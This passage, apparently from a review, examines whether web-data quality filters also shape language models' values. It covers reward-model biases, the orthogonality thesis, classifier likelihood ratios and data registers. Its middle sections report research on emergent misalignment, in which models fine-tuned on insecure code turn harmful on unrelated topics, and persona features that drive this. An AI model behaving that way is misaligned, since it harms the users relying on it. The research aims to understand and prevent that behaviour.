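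Later training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the model's stances little. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, where the two answers in a pair usually express nearly the same stance. When they built pairs that differed in stance, this training, too, could change the model's values. They did not study how much of a model's values comes from pretraining.

Some of the value bias a language model acquires in pretraining appears to survive post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training and so steer what it learns. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on human preferences. One developer had used the same preference data to make two reward models, one from Google's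 Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version variations of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues found that, across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, models built on Llama consistently favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference was medium-sized and already present in the pretrained models. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. They conclude that choosing a base model means choosing values as well as performance.

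This counts against the idea that post-training alone sets values, but it does not link values to data quality. Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides how their makers filtered web text. Reward models built on both also scored near the top of a standard benchmark, so models of broadly similar capability can differ in values, which is consistent with the two-axis view.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

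A well-known idea from philosophy, the orthogonality thesis, seems to give the two-axis view a deeper basis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

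Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact about morality and remain unmoved. But the thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have a desire strong enough to override its beliefs. Bostrom allows exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

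The thesis is about which agents could exist, whereas the dispute over filters is about which properties occur together in actual text. Suppose a crawl contains 100 pages. Forty are careful and honest, forty are careless and dishonest, ten are careful and dishonest, and ten are careless and honest. Every combination exists, so care and honesty are orthogonal in Bostrom's sense. But half of all the pages are honest, compared with 80% of the careful ones, and a filter that keeps the careful pages therefore selects for honesty too. For the two properties to be independent, the share of honest pages would have to be the same in both groups:

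P(honest | careful) = P(honest)

Only counting real pages can show whether this holds.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also does not refute the claim that quality and values are inseparable, because that claim is about the methods developers have. Bostrom notes that a combination can be logically possible but not easy to build in practice. A highly capable model with any given set of values might be possible even if no known way of training on web text would produce it. He also thinks an artificial mind copied directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Language models are not brain copies, but they do learn from human writing.

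Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that the thesis does not apply to language models at all. He argues that they learn facts and norms from the same sentences and choose words that are plausible by both standards. A model will complete "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", because that is what most authors would write.

This is a good reason to expect knowledge and values to be correlated in human text, but it does not show that developers cannot separate them. Which ending is plausible depends on the preceding words, and a very different one becomes likely after a page of extremist posts. GPT-3 learned from human writing and still produced hate speech. Bhatia and colleagues' models also changed their stances on immigration while keeping their benchmark scores.

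### The choice of benchmarks

The main objection to defining quality by results remains that choosing the tests is itself a value judgement. Penedo and colleagues chose eight benchmarks on statistical grounds. Scores had to vary little between runs, rise steadily during training, and exceed chance even in small models. Li and colleagues likewise based their main average on 22 tasks that give a clear signal at small scale.

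These are sensible rules for measurement, but they favour skills that a small model can already show. None of Penedo and colleagues' eight benchmarks measures how well a model understands a minority dialect or how it answers a political question. If a filter removed every page in some dialect, the model's scores might not drop. The most useful training text differs between benchmarks, so a different set could have led to a different filter.

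Defenders of the view can reply that this is a fault in the tests and leaves the method intact. In Albalak and colleagues' formula, f can be any property of the trained model that someone can measure. Li and colleagues name fairness, multilinguality and safety as important directions in which to extend their benchmark. A developer could add a test of dialect understanding and choose the filter that maximises

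f = K + λ·D

where K is the score on knowledge, D is the score on dialect, and λ is the weight given to dialect. Suppose filter A scores 40 on knowledge and 20 on dialect, and filter B scores 38 and 30. B wins whenever λ is above 0.2.

The reply is good, but part of the objection is still correct. No experiment can determine what λ should be, so a developer must still make a value judgement when choosing it. That judgement is at least explicit, so people who disagree can argue for a different number, whereas a preference hidden in a reference corpus is hard even to notice. If one filter did best on both tests, the choice of λ would not matter.

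Measuring a model's values this way would be harder than measuring its knowledge. Researchers can give a small base model a multiple-choice exam straight after pretraining, but much of an assistant's conduct appears only after post-training, so they would have to post-train a model for each candidate filter before comparing the results. Li and colleagues found a correlation between small and large models, but they measured accuracy, and rankings by fairness or political stance might not carry over in the same way.

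## The view that they are separate but linked through training

On a third view, quality and values are different properties of a text, but a model learns them together when it learns to predict text. Neither property determines the other, since a forum post can be badly spelt but generous, or carefully written but cruel. However, careful and careless writers tend to differ in other ways too, and a model can learn those differences. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have given the most detailed accounts of how this might happen, though they were trying to explain the behaviour of assistants rather than the effects of web filters.

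### Correlation in the data and coupling in learning

Suppose a town is arguing about a bypass. The local newspaper, which is edited, supports the road, while most posts on an unedited residents' forum oppose it. A filter trained on news prose keeps the newspaper and drops the forum, so the training data contains fewer arguments against the bypass. Because quality and viewpoint are correlated in the data, the filter also changes the mix of viewpoints, which would affect any learner, however simple.

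Now suppose a model has learned from both sources, and a developer trains it further on sloppy product descriptions that never mention roads. If the model then argues against the bypass more often, the cause is coupling in learning. In the earlier text, the people who wrote sloppily also opposed the road, so the model learned to associate the two traits, and further training on one strengthened the other.

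Coupling depends on a correlation somewhere in the earlier text, but it can act through later text that contains no opinions. Correlation and coupling need different remedies. A developer could restore the balance of arguments by keeping equal amounts of text for and against the bypass. But the opponents would still write more casually than the supporters, so a model could still learn to associate casual writing with opposition to the bypass.

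*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) similarly treats each statement in web text as the work of an agent with its own beliefs and style. In its example, the agent "BBC" believes that COVID vaccines are safe and writes formally. It hypothesises that truthful agents resemble one another enough to form a group, or persona, and that a model infers the persona from the text so far and continues in that persona. If truthful agents had nothing in common except the truth of what they wrote, the model would have no such group to recognise.

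### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

Let c be the text so far, w a possible next word and a a type of author. The best prediction is

p(w | c) = Σₐ p(w | a, c) · p(a | c)

Each type of author makes some next words more likely than others, and the formula weights each type by its probability given the text so far, p(a | c). Nobody tells the model who wrote a page, but it will predict the next word better if it keeps track of something like p(a | c), and pretraining rewards better prediction.

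In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 unsigned articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the propositions it produced matched that type's beliefs.

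Real authors are much harder to sort, and Andreas says that real models do not infer authors' beliefs so cleanly. He also cites a 2017 experiment in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, developed a single neuron that distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92% accuracy.

Developers can also tell the model where a page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the benchmark average of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% when a trivia site's address was added to the questions and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. In a separate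 test, adding Wikipedia's address made the model's free writing less toxic. Source labels therefore affected both capability and conduct, as the linked view predicts, although the two tests used different labels.

A page's quality score seems to be a less useful training label than its source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models on FineWeb-Edu with various labels. A model given full web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a model without labels did after 100 billion, when the test prompts included five worked examples. The educational score brought no clear benefit, but this is weak evidence against a role for quality, because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that score 3 or more, so the label varied little. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported from their own training schedule.

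A model can also learn how far to rely on a source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) marked statements with one of two random strings. Statements with one string agreed with the rest of the training data, and statements with the other contradicted it. When the model later trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those with the reliable string, although nothing in the new data showed which statements were true. The difference was small but grew with model size.

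### The persona accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

Interest in personas grew after researchers discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In pretraining, a model may learn to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Training on bad answers strengthens any character likely to give those answers, because this reduces the training error, and the model also picks up the character's other habits.

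Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Many features could make the model more or less harmful when the researchers turned them up or down. The feature with the strongest effect responded most to web passages in which morally questionable characters speak. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses this account to suggest a rule of thumb, which is that developers imagine who would be good at the training task and consider how that person would act in other situations.

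In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic apply the same reasoning to post-training in general. They treat an AI assistant as a character that the underlying model simulates, and each training answer as evidence about that character. This explains why the wording of a request matters. Insecure code suggests malice, among other things, if nobody asked for it, but only obedience if the user did. Marks and colleagues report that adding a request for insecure code to the training prompts prevents the broader harm.

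Helpful characters may also come from web text. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that best restored good conduct in the harmful models responded most strongly, on web pages, to instructional and explanatory writing, which also gets high educational scores. A filter like FineWeb-Edu's might therefore strengthen the character that a developer later wants the assistant to have. OpenAI does not draw this connection, and testing it would require comparing models trained with and without the filter.

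### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how one piece of evidence about an author can change predictions on other subjects. Suppose that 5% of authors are harmful and write insecure code 40% of the time, while ordinary authors do so 2% of the time. (All the figures are invented.) After one insecure sample, the probability that the author is harmful is

P(harmful | insecure) = (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.039 ≈ 0.51

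The probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.51 because harmful authors are twenty times as likely to write such code.

Suppose also that harmful authors give dangerous medical advice 30% of the time and ordinary authors 1% of the time. Before the sample, the chance of dangerous advice was 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 2.5%. After the sample, it is about 16%, although the sample had nothing to do with medicine. If the prompt had asked for insecure code, and both kinds of author would have supplied it equally often, the sample would be no evidence about the author and the chance would remain 2.5%.

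On this view, a filter on pretraining data changes the starting probability. If it halved the share of harmful authors to 2.5%, the same insecure sample would raise the probability to only 0.34. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call a base model's starting tendencies its "alignment prior". They cut harmful choices from 45% to 9% by adding pretraining text about well-behaved AI.

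### Where the example is too simple

The example includes only harmful and ordinary authors, but careless people write insecure code too. Suppose 5% of authors are harmful, 15% are careless and 80% are ordinary, and careless authors write insecure code as often as harmful ones. Given one insecure sample, the probability is 0.21 that its author is harmful and 0.63 that its author is careless. Leaving out careless authors may be the example's most important omission for web filtering, because bad spelling or a messy page is probably a much weaker sign of malice than a security hole. A model trained on such pages might become less careful without becoming less kind. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that there are several characters, since obviously wrong answers tended to activate features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong ones a feature for understatement.

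The example also stops after one sample. If samples were independent, a second would raise the probability from 0.51 to 0.95, but real models respond more slowly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 prompts with up to 128 example answers from characters such as a narcissist. A formula with two hypotheses, like the one above, predicted how strongly the model would take on the character. Its predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But the formula had to count N examples as N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, 100 examples would count as only ten. These experiments changed the model's prompts and internal activity but not its weights, so they show that a model can behave like Bayes' rule when it processes a prompt, not that it learns that way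 in training.

Marks and colleagues call the idea that training simply updates a model's guesses about authors "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. In one test, a coin flip decided whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a harmless dice problem or a request to help poison a city's water. The model had to complete the user's message reporting the result. It assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. A model that only predicted what users write should have done the same, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the assistant's turns. Anthropic is also unsure whether the persona account will hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

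Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares author inference with a rival explanation, accumulation, in which training adjusts whatever helps with the narrow task and some adjustments happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, and separately on the same code presented as teaching material. The first training step on the plain insecure code pushed the model further towards harmful answers on other subjects than the teaching version did, as author inference predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and after full training harmful answers were, if anything, more common with the teaching version. These results modestly support author inference, but they come from a single model.

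Most of this evidence also comes from training on an assistant's answers, so it may not apply directly to web filtering. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of a million web documents for the text that most activates harmful persona features, which turned up stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written pages did not reliably make models harmful, but training on model-generated question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the format of the answers, or a model's way of phrasing them, plays an important part. One possible reason is that a model treats a villain's speech in a story as evidence about the villain rather than about the assistant. If so, low-quality web pages may affect an assistant's values much less than low-quality example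 answers do.

### Predictions of the three views

The one-axis column below gives the strongest form of that view, which includes the inseparability claim.

| Question | One axis | Two axes | Linked through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do quality scores respond to? | Resemblance to the prose of favoured groups | Usefulness for the chosen tests | Style and usefulness, plus whatever occurs alongside them |
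| Whom do filters remove? | Mainly writers of other dialects and less privileged groups | Authors of less useful pages, whatever their group | Some groups more than others, depending on the filter and the reference text |
| Do filters shift viewpoint? | Yes, towards the views of the reference authors | Little or not at all | Only where viewpoint and style are correlated |
| Does poor data change a model's values? | Yes | No, it only makes the model less capable | Yes, if it suggests a careless or harmful author and the context does not explain it |
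| Can values change while capability stays fixed? | No | Yes | Yes, though some methods will affect both |

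## What quality scores respond to

A classifier like GPT-3's learns to tell a reference corpus from the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that it ranks each page by how much more probable the page is in the reference corpus than on the web. Writing that is common in both therefore gets only a middling score, although developers often assume that the classifier finds the web pages most like the reference corpus.

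### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages. Let p_R(x) be the probability of document x in the reference corpus and p_W(x) its probability on the web. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the reference corpus is

s(x) = ½·p_R(x) / (½·p_R(x) + ½·p_W(x)) = p_R(x) / (p_R(x) + p_W(x))

An ideal classifier would output exactly this number as its score. Dividing top and bottom by p_W(x), and writing r(x) for the ratio p_R(x) / p_W(x), gives

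s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))

The score rises whenever the ratio r rises, so sorting pages by score gives the same order as sorting them by r. Training on more web pages than reference documents would lower the scores but leave the order unchanged.

Suppose step-by-step explanations have a probability of 0.02 in the reference corpus and 0.001 on the web, while product reviews have a probability of 0.05 in both. (These figures are invented.) An explanation scores 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 0.95, and a review scores 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05), or 0.5. Reviews are more common than explanations in the reference corpus, but they score lower because they are equally common on the web.

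The ratio also shows when a viewpoint would affect the score. If style and viewpoint are independent within each corpus, the ratio splits into two factors:

r = [p_R(style) / p_W(style)] × [p_R(view) / p_W(view)]

If formal prose makes up 90% of the reference corpus and 30% of the web, formality triples a page's ratio. If supporters of some policy write 70% of the pages about it in both corpora, the viewpoint factor is 1, so viewpoint doesn't affect the score even though the reference corpus is one-sided. If they write 70% of those pages in the reference corpus but only half on the web, the factor is 1.4 for supporters and 0.6 for opponents. The comparison therefore requires a survey of who wrote the web as well as one of who wrote the reference corpus, like the one by Gururangan and colleagues.

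Real classifiers only approximate the ideal one, and they can respond to accidental differences between the reference texts and the web. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a set of model-written answers, as one reference corpus. Its texts are shorter than those on the web, and the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Removing the long documents from OpenOrca did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when they matched the length of the web examples to that of the reference texts.

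### Loss on the reference corpus

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered against five reference sets, keeping a smaller and smaller share of the top-scoring pages. Accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematics pages, where the strictest filter probably chose overly specialised text.

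The study also measured each model's loss on the reference set, meaning how badly it predicted that text. If filtering brought the training data closer to the reference set, this loss should fall as the filter keeps fewer pages. For four of the five sets, it fell at first and then rose again. For two of those four, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. Accuracy and prediction improved together only when ARC-Easy served as its own reference set.

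The likelihood ratio explains the curve. In the invented example, a strict filter keeps the explanations and drops all the reviews, so the model never sees a kind of text that makes up 5% of the reference corpus. The researchers found this pattern when they sorted one reference set into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the highest-scoring group fell steadily, while loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. In effect, the classifier also filters the reference set, favouring the part least like the ordinary web, which was also the part closest to the benchmark questions.

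Importance sampling methods try to match the reference set directly. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling produced a model that predicted OpenOrca better than the model trained on the classifier's selection did, but scored lower on the benchmark.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested the common belief that developers filter only because they lack enough reference text. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web and treated the result as a practically unlimited reference set. They then trained a second classifier on this set and kept the top 1% of its selection. A model trained on the large reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, and a model trained on the second selection reached 53.8%. However, the large set was itself filtered web text, and the second filter was much stricter than the first, so the experiment did not compare filtering with training on carefully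 chosen writing. The researchers conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and they advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. That advice doesn't fit well with their own result, since the more accurate model was trained on a top 1% selection.

### The comparison with scrambled text

If a quality score measured something like cleanliness, text with a high score should be good training for reading text with a low one, as someone who learns from clear print can also read a smudged page. Nait Saada and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A clean dataset is "better conditioned" than a dirty one if

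loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

With unlimited data and perfect training, this could happen only by chance, because no training data prepares a model for a kind of text better than text of that kind. In practice, training is imperfect, and cleaner data can be easier to learn from.

Researchers controlled the quality of datasets by shuffling the words in a chosen share of documents. Models trained on less scrambled data usually made better predictions, even on the more scrambled data, except when they were trained on entirely unscrambled text. The datasets fell roughly along a single scale from worse to better.

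When researchers divided web pages into bands by a classifier's quality score, models trained on middling bands predicted text in both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those bands themselves. The researchers infer that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. Filtering by the score still raises benchmark accuracy, but the result counts against treating it as a general scale of how well made a text is, which might or might not also track the text's values.

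### Wikipedia style and the educational score

FineWeb-Edu uses no reference corpus, and its score is designed to predict a large model's ratings of teaching value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether a change of style alone could raise the score. They instructed another large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to restructure 100,000 random FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles, changing only the presentation. The mean educational score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from two Nvidia classifiers of the same design rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

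An average rise of 0.3 points matters most for pages near the cut-off of 3. According to the paper's abstract, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would newly admit about 7% of pages, but the detailed results give 6% for that classifier, and just over 7% and 5% for the Nvidia classifiers. At a stricter cut-off of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier still let through about 1%.

Some of this rise is consistent with the written standard, which includes coherence and clear style, and a Wikipedia-style version of a rambling page may well be easier to learn from. But human raters gave lower scores than the large model did to the pages that gained most from restyling, so the classifier's leniency seems to come from the large model's ratings, which it was trained to reproduce.

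Quality scores respond to a page's subject as well as its style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subject areas and sampled 20,000 from each. Science was among the highest-scoring areas, while several others rarely reached the cut-off. Restyling the pages raised the average score in all 26 areas. A page's educational score depends on its subject, its style and how well it teaches, and the single number doesn't show how much each contributed.

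### Which registers make good training data

On the two-axis view, a filter is judged by whether the text it favours improves a model. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) provide a check on this in *Register Always Matters* by sorting web text by register instead of quality score. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of nine main registers, two narrower ones and one hybrid, for up to 100 billion tokens, and tested each model on nine standard benchmarks.

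The models trained on song lyrics and poems, machine-translated pages, and advertising performed worst. All three did worse than random guessing on the harder half of ARC. The model trained on pages that mix instructions with information performed best, followed by those trained on descriptions of things or people and on how-to instructions. The opinion register, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, came fourth. News was among the worst, and Myntti and colleagues note that this conflicts with work by de la Rosa and colleagues on Norwegian.

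Opinion was even more useful in combination with other registers. A mixture of the three best registers did much better when opinion was added, even though this reduced the share of each of the three. The mixture with opinion also produced a better model than FineWeb did. Adding discussion forums and transcribed speech lowered the scores again.

These rankings depend heavily on the test:

| Register | Did well on | Did badly on |
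|---|---|---|
| How-to instructions | Physical reasoning, sentence completion | MMLU, everyday knowledge |
| Information pages | MMLU, science questions | Most other tests |
| Narrative | Social situations, working out whom a pronoun refers to | Harder science questions |
| Opinion | Social situations, pronouns, everyday knowledge | No consistent weakness reported |

Small gaps are weak evidence, because only one model was trained on each dataset. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of the tests measures how well a model writes verse, so lyrics had no chance to do well. Still, the results for news and opinion are hard to reconcile with a simple one-axis view. Edited news is a large part of what GPT-3's filter treated as good, but it made poor training data here. Reviews and sermons are full of their authors' values, and a developer who cared only about benchmarks would have a reason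 to keep them. The experiment doesn't show which opinions help.

### Topic and format in the scores

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, asked how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of pages. Their tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or entertainment, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial, academic writing or comment section. They used a large model to label a sample of pages, trained two small classifiers on those labels, and applied the classifiers to a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format turned out to be nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means either determines the other.

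Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on different mixtures of formats, then fitted a formula that predicts a mixture's result on a benchmark. The best mixture differed greatly between the two benchmarks they targeted, so whether a page is good data depends on the benchmark. For MMLU, the best mixture contained far more science and technology than the web does, as well as more history and health, and it favoured academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, it contained more pages on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials.

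They then measured the proportions of topics and formats that two quality filters produce, and built datasets with the same proportions by picking pages at random within each combination of topic and format. Models of one billion parameters trained on each dataset gave these averages over nine tests:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web text with basic cleaning | 51.6% |
| Chosen by FineWeb-Edu's score | 54.2% |
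| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 53.8% |
| Chosen by DCLM's score | 55.1% |
| Random pages in DCLM's proportions | 52.8% |

Matching only the proportions of topics and formats kept 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. On MMLU the shares were 73% and 56%. Most of FineWeb-Edu's average gain therefore comes from preferring certain subjects and kinds of page, and comparatively little from finding the better pages among them. DCLM's score must respond to something else within each topic and format. Its reference corpus consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, so a classifier trained on it could learn to recognise an assistant's patient, explanatory manner on any subject. Wettig and colleagues suggest that misspellings and factual errors, which their labels ignore, may also play a part. Factual errors are the less likely factor, because the scores from GPT-3's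 classifier corresponded poorly to the judgements of fact-checkers as well as essay graders.

Choosing individual pages by quality score added only 0.4 points of benchmark accuracy beyond what FineWeb-Edu's proportions gave, and it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. On web text held back from training, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on basic cleaned text, 12.9 for the model trained with FineWeb-Edu's proportions, and 14.7 for the model trained on the pages FineWeb-Edu actually selected.

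### Separate cut-offs for each topic and format

One remedy for a score that mixes subject with merit is to compare each page only with others of its kind. Wettig and colleagues first decided how many tokens to take from each combination of topic and format, then kept the highest-scoring pages within each combination. A fashion tutorial is then ranked against other fashion tutorials rather than physics lectures. Using FineWeb-Edu's score this way raised average benchmark accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2%. On HellaSwag, where ordinary FineWeb-Edu filtering had done worse than no quality filter, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 62.5%. With DCLM's score, the average rose from 55.1% to 56.1%.

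The researchers chose the proportions to suit MMLU and HellaSwag, so the gain doesn't come from neutrality. The method moves the choice of subjects out of the score and into a list of numbers that anyone can read and dispute. A developer who wanted the web's own balance of topics could keep the top-scoring tenth of each topic. Developers can evidently get gains of this size without judging the quality of the prose, since the tuned proportions reached 54.6% with no quality score, slightly above FineWeb-Edu.

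Separate cut-offs remove only the differences that the labels describe. Two tutorials on the same subject, one in formal English and one in dialect, still face the same cut-off, and the score can favour the formal one. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends the educational score to many languages and reports lower scores for languages missing from the classifier's training, although the classifier could still tell encyclopedia text from ordinary web text in those languages. A single cut-off for all languages would similarly penalise those languages because the classifier was not trained on them.

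### Several ratings instead of one

Another remedy is to rate different qualities separately. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, used four: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. For each quality, GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of texts and chose the one that had more of it. A smaller model then learned ratings s that fit these choices through

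P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

Two texts with equal ratings each win half of their comparisons, and a text rated one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time. The researchers rated 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion by each quality in turn, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the change in average accuracy over ten tasks, compared with choosing pages at random.

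| Pages selected for | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Writing style | +0.1 |
| Required expertise | +1.1 |
| Facts and trivia | +1.3 |
| Educational value | +1.8 |
| Equal mixture of the four selections | +0.8 |

Polished writing improved the models' general text prediction as much as anything else did, but it hardly helped on the tests. If that holds for larger models, a developer could stop favoring polished writing and lose almost no measured capability. Selecting pages for their resemblance to English Wikipedia did 2.0 points worse than choosing them at random.

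The effect of a quality rating also depends on how strictly the developer applies it. In the table's experiments, Wettig and colleagues drew pages at random with a probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s was the page's rating and τ was 2. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1, so a page one standard deviation above average was about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as an average page. This kept far more variety than taking only the top pages. For educational value, taking only the top pages gave the same average accuracy but raised perplexity on general text from 8.91 to 10.59.

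Ratings of separate qualities also respond to things other than the qualities they name. Some pages got high educational ratings because they were about schools and universities, whether or not they taught anything. When the researchers used the ratings to draw a tenth of a collection of websites, selection by educational value kept 16% of those about research and universities and 6% of those about women's fashion. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) splits educational value into six further ratings. Across about 15,000 teaching materials, four combinations of the six captured 95% of the variation. If the six ratings were uncorrelated and varied equally, capturing that much would take six combinations, so the ratings overlap, but they are far from measuring one thing.

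Later systems use many more labels. Idahl, Droste and colleagues argue in *propella-1* (2026) that a single score may reject a careful legal analysis because it isn't a lesson and accept a lesson full of advertising. Their models give each document 18 labels, including separate ones for writing quality, educational value, reasoning, commercial bias and safety. A developer can then select pages with deep reasoning and little advertising without filtering on writing quality. *CuraWeb* (2026) has four separate ratings for expression, such as grammar and coherence, four for usefulness and one for safety. *Meta-rater* (2025) rates professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

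In practice, people often combine the separate labels into a single score. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, combines seven of the 18 labels into a score from 0 to 132, with double weight for writing quality, educational value, reasoning and freedom from advertising, but leaves out safety. A rating prompt in *FIRE* (2025) instead defines an informative text as one that is well formatted, contains usable knowledge and does "strictly NOT have any harmful, racist, sexist, etc. content". The model gives a single yes or no for all three criteria, so the prompt itself puts quality and values on one axis.

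A prompt can favour convention even when it contains no moral terms. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a general rubric of five ratings plus an overall score, and acknowledges that the rubric probably "conflates conventionality with quality" for program code, since tidy boilerplate scored higher.

### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

A third remedy is to rewrite low-scoring pages while keeping their content. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) took web pages filtered only by basic rules and prompted Llama 3.3 70B to identify each page's purpose and then write an improved version. They kept the best tenth of the rewrites and mixed them with the best tenth of the original pages. About 82% of the added text came from pages the usual filter would have discarded.

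Training on a mixture of the filtered originals and the rewritten pages raised the average over 22 tasks, compared with training on the filtered originals alone, by 1.0 points for a model of one billion parameters, 1.3 for three billion and 2.5 for seven billion. At the largest size, accuracy on MMLU rose from 32.6% to 44.7%. So the discarded pages contained useful material, and the filter missed it partly because of how the pages were written. The rewriting model may also have added knowledge, in which case the gains overstate how much useful material the pages contained. Models trained only on rewrites did worse than models trained on the filtered originals, so the rewrites could not replace human text.

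Changing only the style helped much less. When Nguyen and colleagues added another project's Wikipedia-style paraphrases of middling pages, the results ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6, depending on model size and the mixing ratio. Wikipedia style raised the educational scores of the 100,000 restyled pages, but in this comparison it did little to improve pages as training data.

Rewriting may preserve what a group of people know while removing how they say it. A rewriter could turn "town so dead lol" into "The town is quiet", which keeps the report but loses the register and the writer's boredom. The classifier that then picks the best rewrites adds to this effect, because its examples of good text are assistant-style answers. How much of the corpus this affects depends on the method. *RePro* (2025) found that, for three earlier rewriting methods, between 31% and 42.5% of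 the rewrites that passed a quality classifier came from low-quality pages, and that its own method converted substantially more. A developer who wants the model to understand dialect would have to keep some of the originals as well.

### Fingerprints that survive training

Rewriting does not erase every trace of how a developer selected the text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a small model to identify which dataset a passage came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all start from Common Crawl and go through similar cleaning, yet the model classified passages from the three correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Datasets filtered with a modern quality classifier were even easier to identify.

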